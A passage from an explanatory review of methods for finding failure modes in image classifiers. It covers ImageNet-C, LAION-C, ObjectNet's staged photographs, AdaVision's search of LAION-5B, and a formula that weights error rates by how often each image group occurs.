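They conclude that there is no need to photograph bad weather, at least for comparing models. That seems too strong, because they correlated plain scores without removing the effect of general quality, and better models tend to do better everywhere. In the 2020 study, plain accuracy on ImageNet already explained 95% of the variation in accuracy on ObjectNet. The correlation of 0.759 is therefore compatible with the low correlations in that study.

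Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so a simulation may not test the condition it is named after. An engineer can check a simulation by recreating some of the failures in front of a camera, as Leclerc and colleagues did when they found 85% agreement between 3DB's renderings and photographs.

### Models trained on the web

Current models learn from far more varied images than ImageNet's, so a good score on ImageNet-C may mean that a model copes well with unfamiliar damage, or just that it saw a lot of blur in training. In the LAION-C study, Li and colleagues found that recent models' scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, so they designed six distortions that are rare on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical strips.

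They tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and had 19 people sort the same kinds of image into 16 categories. The distortions were hard for many models, but the best models matched or beat the best people. People had usually done better than models in earlier tests of this kind.

LAION-C supports the trade-off between naturalness and reach in one respect, because the researchers had to accept highly artificial images to find modifications that weren't already in a web-trained model's training data. However, an engineer looking for failures in ordinary use has little reason to test artificial changes such as bent strips. The amount of blur and noise on the web is also evidence that blurred and noisy pictures are natural in the sense of being likely.

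The older finding about transfer seems to hold for at least some of these models. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, a version of CLIP designed for robustness scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, which was lower than the ordinary version's score. SigLIP 2 did best in nearly every test, and the researchers suggest that its training data may be the reason.

*Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports a method that improves CLIP on corrupted images and on four other test sets, including ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2, where it beats the strongest earlier method by 0.7 to 1.7 points. But the method adapts the model to the test images as they arrive, so its success on both kinds of image doesn't show that robustness to one produces robustness to the other.

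### Photographing unusual arrangements

A searcher who needs an image of a chair lying on its side in a bathroom can put one there and photograph it. Barbu and colleagues used this approach to build ObjectNet, a set of 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of household object. They hired people online to photograph objects in their own homes, and chose each arrangement at random from four rooms, three camera angles and 50 object rotations. An animation on the worker's phone showed how to turn the object, and a box over the camera's view showed its final position.

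The task took workers about a minute and a half per object and paid about $10 an hour. Workers took 95,824 photographs, and the researchers rejected about 48% of them. Many workers had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object. At these rates, the pay comes to about $24,000, or 48 cents for each photograph kept, not counting the cost of checking the photographs and building the software.

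Six well-known networks were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet for the 113 classes the two datasets share. The researchers attribute the drop to ObjectNet's varied rooms, angles and rotations. They note that its photographs are easy in other ways, since most objects are near the centre and few are hidden.

Later work disputed how much of the drop comes from the arrangements. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) notes that ImageNet photographs often show a single object, while ObjectNet's usually show several. A network's error may therefore come from naming another object in the picture rather than failing to recognise the labelled one. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) tested this by cropping the photographs to a box around the labelled object, which raised accuracy by about 10 points over the original results. *Contemplating real-world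 object classification* (2021) reported a gain of 10 to 15 points, or 20 to 30 when the same code ran on both the boxes and the full photographs. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

Even a gain of 25 points would leave accuracy well below that on ImageNet. But the comparison isn't quite fair in either direction, because cropping also enlarges the object, as it does with ImageNet-A, and the ImageNet photographs were not cropped. A better test would crop both sets and compare accuracy across rotations, rooms and camera angles.

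ObjectNet could support such a test because its objects were arranged at random. If networks do worse on objects in bathrooms, it is unlikely to be because people keep odd-looking objects there. The randomness isn't perfect, since some objects are hard to balance and the rejected photographs may have been the awkward ones. Each class also has only about 160 photographs for 600 possible arrangements, so most arrangements are missing for any one class, and the set is better at measuring the effect of a rotation across all objects.

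ObjectNet shows that a searcher can reach unusual arrangements with unmodified photographs. These arrangements are less likely to occur in use, though, because few users will ever photograph an upside-down chair in a bathroom from above. The method also works only for objects that people have at home and can safely move, so it can't be used to stage a bus on a foggy night.

### Searching five billion pictures

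A photograph of that bus may already exist. In their paper on AdaVision, Gao and colleagues make almost the same complaint about earlier tests as Casper and colleagues do, and they respond by searching a much larger collection, LAION-5B.

In a test of the program, 40 people had 15 to 20 minutes per round to find failures in image classification, object detection or captioning. With the full program, which suggests new topics and looks for more images like earlier failures, they found nearly twice as many failures as with a plain text search. Twelve of the 40 found at least two distinct failure modes with the full program, compared with one using plain search.

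In a separate experiment on six ImageNet classes, including bananas and brooms, the researchers compared AdaVision's descriptions with Domino's captions. For each description, they retrieved new images from LAION-5B and labelled the first 50 that matched it, leaving out any that AdaVision's users had already seen. The table shows how often two classifiers failed on these images. Domino has two figures because they tried two ways of writing its captions.

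| Description | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| From Domino | 8.6% and 7.3% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
| From AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

AdaVision's users looked for failures only in ViT-H/14, so the result for the ResNet-50 shows that their descriptions also apply to another network. The comparison favours AdaVision somewhat, because a person had already tested its descriptions on many images, while Domino used only ImageNet's validation set. But the figures leave out the many Domino captions that made no sense or named the wrong object.

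The failures also occurred outside LAION-5B. When the researchers collected images for AdaVision's descriptions from Google Image Search, ViT-H/14 got 23% of them wrong, compared with 27% of a fresh sample from LAION-5B. They then trained the model further on 600 of the LAION-5B images, and its error rate on both sets fell to about 9%. Its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%.

A pool of this size therefore extends the reach of a search of real images, but retrieving the right images is difficult. Gao and colleagues report that CLIP's retrieval gets worse as descriptions become more complex, especially when they involve relations among several things. This is a particular problem for combination failures, because CLIP may return images that show only one of the features. Gao and colleagues also warn that the pool may be unsuitable for specialised images such as medical scans. The pool also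 contains images that aren't photographs, so users have to reject the unrealistic ones.

### The routes side by side

The table compares four ways of finding failures. "Modifying photographs" covers rotations, colour shifts, edits and pasting.

| | Mining a test set | Searching a large pool | Staging photographs | Modifying photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main cost | One run of the model per image | An indexed pool and a user's time | Pay for photographers | Many runs per photograph |
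| Labels | Needed for every image | Users judge some results as they go | Come from the instructions | Carry over from the original |
| Human effort | Describing groups, checking labels | Guiding the search | Taking and checking photographs | Choosing changes, checking labels |
| Estimates frequency in use? | Yes, if the set resembles use | No | No | No |
| Shows cause? | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, for what chance decided | Yes, if nothing else changed |

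Some tests of modified images need no labels. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) compares a model's embedding of an image before and after a change, and treats a large difference as a lack of robustness. Skipping labels makes testing easier, but the comparison measures stability rather than correctness, so a model that calls a bus a lorry both before and after the change would look robust.

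Only a sample of the images a model will meet can show how often a failure mode occurs. The other routes can still measure how badly the model does when it does occur, and an engineer can combine the two figures. If $P(g)$ is the share of images in use that belong to group $g$, and $e(g)$ is the model's error rate on that group, then the overall error rate is

$$\sum_g P(g)\,e(g),$$

provided that every image belongs to exactly one group. Suppose that a classifier gets 60% of overturned chairs wrong and 10% of upright ones. If one chair in 200 is overturned, the overall error rate is 10.25%, and overturned chairs hardly matter. For a robot that searches damaged buildings, one chair in five might be overturned. The error rate would then be 20%, and overturned chairs would account for more than half of the errors. The engineer can estimate $P(g)$ from a few hundred ordinary images if the group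 is common, without running the classifier on them, and can stage or edit photographs to estimate $e(g)$.

### No direct comparison

No published study seems to have searched for one model's failure modes both by mining existing images and by modifying them, and then compared the two lists. Taori and colleagues come closest, since they tested the same networks on modified and unmodified images, but they compared scores and did not look for failure modes. AdaVision and Domino were compared on the same two classifiers, but both methods search existing images.

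Such a study would be fairly simple. Researchers could run a slice discovery method on a labelled test set, search over edits of the same photographs, and test every resulting description on new, unmodified photographs. The overlap would give a rough estimate of how many failure modes both searches missed. If slice discovery found 20 real failure modes and editing found 15, with 5 in common, the usual estimate of the total would be 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The two searches would have found 30 of these, so about half would remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If both tend to find the most obvious failures, the true total is higher.
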